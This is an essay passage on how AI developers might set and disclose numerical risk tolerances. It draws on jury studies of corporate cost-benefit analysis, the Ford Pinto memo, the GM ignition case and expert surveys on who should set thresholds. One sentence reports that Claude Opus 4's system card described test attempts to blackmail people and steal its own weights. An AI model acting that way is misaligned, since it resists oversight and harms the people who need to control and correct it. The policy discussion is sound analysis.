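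In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, on top of compensation, after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu were severely burned. The company had analysed the risk of burn injuries and the cost of changing the design. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested whether jurors are harsher on a company that has done such an analysis.

He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a description of a car accident. The versions differed in whether and how the manufacturer had weighed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done an analysis, and even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. A company that placed a higher value on life, as government agencies do, received a larger penalty, apparently because participants used the company's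 figure as a starting point.

An earlier case shows how a jury might reason. A six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash, and a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. A new latch would have cost $0.50 per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. Viscusi suggests that jurors in such cases compare the fifty cents with the child's death and ignore the probability of an accident. Economists prefer to compare the cost with the value of the expected lives saved, but that might also have favoured the new latch. If preventing a death is worth $9.1 million, the figure US transport regulators were using in 2015, a $0.50 part is worth fitting if it saves more than one life per 18 million vehicles. Chrysler held that the original latch posed no significant risk.

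Legal scholars have disputed this line of research. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert argues that related work by Viscusi and Reid Hastie fails to make the case for changing the law. Survey respondents also have much less information than real jurors, who hear evidence from both sides and must persuade one another. Viscusi later found in *Punitive Damages* that awards varied with how the parties presented the analysis. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (2000), state judges made fewer errors about risk than the mock jurors and were less inclined to expect zero risk. The experiments are reasonable evidence that an explicit trade-off can hurt a company in court, but they don't show how large the penalty would be for an AI developer. The participants judged car makers, and a jury might think differently about a company whose product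 a criminal had misused.

### The Ford Pinto memo

The best-known example of this danger is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s. In one case, a Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, according to the appeal court's opinion in Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages*. A court later reduced the punitive award.

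Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) told the story most people know, in which Ford delayed cheap improvements for eight years because a cost-benefit analysis showed that their costs would exceed their benefits. The magazine also published figures from a Ford memo under the title *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

| Item in Ford's memo | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of a safer fuel system | 180 deaths at $200,000, 180 serious burns at $67,000 and 2,100 vehicles at $700 | $49.5 million |
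| Costs | 12.5 million cars and light trucks at $11 | $137 million |

Ford prepared the memo in 1973 to argue against a proposed federal rule, using a value of life that came from the regulators. The memo was not about the Pinto's weakness in rear-end collisions. Its heading refers to fuel leaks in a rollover test, and its costs cover 12.5 million cars and light trucks, while Mother Jones itself put the number of Pintos at just over two million. According to a WardsAuto correction of its own earlier reference to exploding Pintos, the law professor Gary Schwartz examined the case in 1991 and found that deaths from rear-end Pinto explosions did not number in the thousands.

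Some scholars repeat the popular version too. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun finds Viscusi's results unsurprising given the anger at Ford for rejecting "an eleven dollar safety alteration in each Ford Pinto". But the $11 was the cost per vehicle in the memo about rollovers.

Even with the story corrected, Ford's analysis was wrong because of one input, the $200,000 value of life. That figure was based mostly on the victim's lost output, which puts it far below what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. The $9.1 million used in 2015 would be roughly $1.8 million in 1973 prices. At that value, the 180 deaths alone would come to about $320 million, more than twice the cost of the safer fuel systems, which would have reversed Ford's conclusion. Critics could have challenged the $200,000 figure at the time if Ford had made it public.

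An AI developer's risk limit could easily be misread. A newspaper might report a limit of 5 in a million on the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people under the headline "company accepts 1,000 deaths". A developer can't prevent this, but it can publish its explanation with the limit, so that readers don't first learn of the figure from critics.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Car buyers have some say in how safe their cars are, because they can pay more for extra airbags or buy from a different company. Viscusi argues that informed customers who bear the risk push companies towards the right level of safety. He adds that this doesn't work for hazards such as pollution, which harm people outside the sale, and that governments can use regulation to correct the incentives. A biological attack aided by an AI model is more like pollution, because it could kill people who had never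 used the model.

The developer also earns money from taking the risk. At $9.1 million per life, the 0.002 expected deaths a year in the biology example come to $18,200, which a large AI company might earn in minutes. This could mean that the release is well worth the risk, or that people object to something the calculation leaves out, such as a company imposing a risk on them without asking.

Liability doesn't fully solve the problem. Courts set compensation mainly to cover a family's losses. Much of it is lost earnings, which are about a tenth of the value economists place on a life. A company that expected only to pay compensation would therefore spend too little on safety. After a large attack, it might be unable to pay. At $9.1 million each, a thousand deaths would come to $9.1 billion, and a million deaths to $9.1 trillion, more than any company could pay.

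The lack of consent from people an attack might reach is a stronger argument against letting an AI developer choose the risk limit than against accepting any risk. A defender of the developer can fairly tell anyone who wants zero risk that nobody could get consent from all those people, and that a rule requiring it would let one person block a medicine for everybody else. People also live with risks from other drivers and nearby factories that they never individually approved. But drivers and factories follow limits set by public authorities, and AI developers mostly set their own.

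The developer can also make the exchange fairer. It could carry insurance for third parties, or make sure poorer countries can afford the medicines. Some regulators already give vulnerable people extra protection. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for risks to people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI developer can't draw a similar boundary, since an attack could happen anywhere. But it could state the benefits separately for people who use its models and people who don't, which would show how much of the gain reaches those who only bear the risk.

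### Benefits that the seller estimates

A model's benefits are spread over millions of users, many of whom save only a little time, and some of the largest may be discoveries nobody has made yet. The developer has the best information about how people use the model and the strongest reason to exaggerate its value. Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat, told Business Standard in August 2026 that developers are often best placed to understand their models, but that an inherent tension arises when the same company creates a system and certifies its safety.

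Developers have written a lot about the benefits and risks of AI, but they have rarely weighed one against the other for a particular release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and described it as "the world's best coding model". The model's 123-page system card reported "concerning behavior in Claude Opus 4 along many dimensions", including attempts during tests to blackmail people and steal its own weights, as Newman and colleagues recount. Neither the announcement nor the system card explained how much benefit would justify a given level of risk.

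OpenAI's arguments in 2026 have concerned AI as a whole. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. According to Business Standard, the company argued in its June policy agenda that a good future would not leave most of AI's capabilities and gains in the hands of a few institutions. This addresses who should benefit, but to defend the trade-off fully, OpenAI must also say who bears the harm. It has complained about the competitive disadvantage from its autumn pause, but that falls mainly on OpenAI itself.

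In arguing against stopping alone, Anthropic treats its presence at the frontier as a benefit in itself. This claim may be true, but outsiders can hardly check it, because they would need to know what rivals would have done without Anthropic. It could also justify almost any release, since a company can always say it needs to stay ahead to have influence.

When a company decides whether to release a particular model now, with its present safeguards, the relevant benefit is what people would lose if it waited or added protection, rather than the general benefits. Suppose a three-month delay to the biology model would lead to 25 deaths, a quarter of the yearly benefit, but would let the developer build a better filter. If the worst attack would kill 1,000 people, the filter would have to lower the chance of an attack by 2.5 percentage points to make up for the delay. If an attack could kill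 a million, the filter would only have to lower the chance by 25 in a million. A developer could publish this calculation for each major release, and critics could question each number.

Some benefits are easier for outsiders to check than others. A group of hospitals could record how often the model speeds up a diagnosis, and independent researchers could compare laboratories that use it with those that don't. Claims about cures that might arrive in ten years are much harder to test. A fair comparison would apply the same standard of evidence to risks and benefits, so a developer that dismisses a risk because nobody has demonstrated it shouldn't count undemonstrated cures as a benefit.

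### Numbers that mislead or weaken standards

According to the organisers' account, participants at the 2025 meeting in France acknowledged that every risk threshold contains value judgements and pointed out that numbers can hide this. The imaginary developer's limit of 5 in a million is an arbitrary 1 in 10,000 divided by twenty, but a reader who saw only the final figure might assume it was a scientific finding.

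A numerical risk tolerance contains a value judgement, which is a good reason for the developer to explain how it chose the number. It is a weaker reason to replace the number with a word such as "low", which also contains a value judgement and gives the reader less to examine.

Another worry is that developers will copy the highest published limit. Suppose three developers publish limits of 1, 5 and 20 in a million. The first turns down releases that the third would approve, and its investors ask why. If the first two raise their limits to 20, the total permitted risk increases from 26 to 60 in a million.

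But a public list would also show insurers, large customers and regulators which developer accepts the most risk. Whether standards rise or fall would depend on who reacts to the list. If only competitors do, the most careful company would be under pressure to relax its standards. A legal ceiling of 5 in a million would prevent this and require the third developer to change. Companies can also copy one another without numbers. The clauses that let them relax safeguards when a rival does appeared in frameworks that state no probability of harm.

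### Whether a developer does better to say nothing

A lawyer could reasonably advise an AI developer not to publish a number for its risk tolerance. None of the state laws described earlier requires one. Explicit trade-offs anger people, and a jury may punish the company for having made one. A vague policy is also harder to violate than a precise one.

General Motors shows what can happen to a company that avoids the subject. In 2014 it recalled millions of vehicles with faulty ignition switches, which had caused 13 documented deaths. The 315-page investigation report it commissioned mentioned no study of the switch's safety. Viscusi describes a culture in which officials learned to avoid the word "defect". Staff used the term "GM nod" for when everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done and then did nothing.

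Viscusi argues that this culture was probably a response to earlier verdicts against car makers that had analysed safety openly. He infers this from the history, and a company can neglect safety for many other reasons. Still, silence didn't protect GM from the recalls or the scandal. The regulator's fine was small by comparison. At $35 million, the maximum allowed, it came to about $2.7 million per documented death, less than a third of the value regulators put on preventing a death.

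An AI developer can estimate the risk and publish the result, estimate it and keep the result private, or not estimate it. A private estimate may still come out in court or through an employee, and the company will then have to explain both the number and the secrecy. If the company makes no estimate, it will have no incriminating figure, but it also won't know which safeguards to improve.

The public bears the same risk whether or not the company discloses its decision, so keeping quiet hides the decision without making anyone safer. The lawyer's advice may therefore be right for the company but bad for everyone else. If so, asking developers to disclose the decision anyway is unlikely to be enough. Viscusi proposes legal protection for companies that analyse product risks, combined with stronger penalties based on the value of preventing a death. Courts would judge whether the company struck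 a reasonable balance, and would not punish it just for doing the calculation.

Legal protection for AI developers' risk analyses would need conditions, because a company might otherwise write a favourable analysis after every decision to protect itself. A legislature could protect only analyses that the developer gave to a regulator before the release, and withdraw the protection if the developer left out evidence it knew about. The developer would then be legally safer with an honest estimate on file than without one. A public limit on risk would also help, since a developer could tell a jury that it had met the standard society set, instead of defending a figure it had chosen itself.

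### Who should set the level

Developers know the most about their models and can act quickly. A company can change its rules within days of finding a dangerous ability, whereas New York's lawmakers passed their act in 2025 and it takes effect in 2027. Koessler and colleagues accept that companies should define risk thresholds if regulators don't. But although technical knowledge helps a developer estimate the risk, it doesn't give the developer any special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

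Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators make the trade-off, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives when a company's activities can harm outsiders. Newman and colleagues point to food and medicines, where manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of whether their products are safe. At the Seoul summit, AI companies promised to set their thresholds "with input from trusted actors", but each company can choose those actors itself. Newman and colleagues also doubt that industry initiatives count as independent when leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

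Regulators have weaknesses too. To check whether a company had met a limit, they might have to estimate the risk themselves, and they would have to compete with the companies to hire people with the expertise to do so. They may also come under pressure to protect a national champion. And an attack made possible by an American model could kill people in countries whose governments had no part in setting the American limit. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has advocated an independent oversight body modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to reports cited by Business Standard. Such a body could set a common limit if governments gave it the power.

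Some parts of the decision need no technical knowledge. An ordinary citizen can judge whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one each, or whether a company's customers should benefit from a risk that falls on others. US nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals in 1983, and Koessler and colleagues cite this as a way to include the people affected. The regulators still made the final decision, so the precedent supports consulting the public more than giving it direct control.

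Citizens can advise on the value judgements behind a risk tolerance, and a government can turn them into a limit that voters can hold it responsible for. Developers can then propose capability thresholds and safeguards that meet the limit, and independent analysts can check their estimates. Each group would have some influence over the others' work, since the public needs estimates to see what it would have to give up to get what it prefers, and analysts need to know which harms people care about most.

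### What experts and the public have said

In autumn 2024, the OECD and researchers at Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts how thresholds for advanced AI should work. They invited 379 people and 166 responded, though not everyone answered every question. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

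| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Of the 98 statements, the one experts disagreed with most was that companies alone should set thresholds. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within them (1.44). They wanted input from many groups, but rated input from the public (0.66) lower than input from researchers (1.43) or AI companies (1.12). Some worried that members of the public lack the technical knowledge to contribute.

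The experts were less sure how to choose or use a level of risk. They gave almost equal, moderate support to expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis, and were neutral about relying on the risks people accept in daily life. Their average response was 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically stop a release, mainly because they thought current estimates were unreliable. They did agree that the developer should then examine the system further before deploying it (average 1.49).

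These results describe a particular group, since most of the people invited belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts and nearly two-thirds of those who answered the gender question said they were men. Schuett and colleagues also warn that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so the questions may have implied that they were. Respondents rejected company control so strongly that this finding is probably reliable, but a difference of a few hundredths between two methods means very little.

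The OECD also invited public comments through its website. Respondents had to log in and answer open-ended questions on subjects such as whether limits on computing power are appropriate. Forty-five people responded, of whom eight recommended public consultation and twelve recommended expert assessment. People who find and complete such a form are likely to have a strong interest in AI policy, so their answers can't represent the public.

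Neither group had to say how much risk it would accept. Researchers could find this out through a survey without asking people to name a tiny probability, which participants in earlier surveys of everyday risks found very difficult. Respondents could read about the biology model and choose whether to release it to everyone, offer it only to approved laboratories or withhold it. Researchers could vary the risk estimate between respondents and see at what level the majority's choice changes.

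A survey of how much risk the public would accept would also have to vary the wording of its question. Tetlock's experiments suggest that people would react differently if the question mentioned the company's profits than if it mentioned only patients. If the preferred level of risk changed a hundredfold between the two versions, a regulator could not adopt either answer as the public's limit. It could instead bring a smaller group together for several days, let them question analysts and people on both sides, and ask again once they had considered the whole trade-off.
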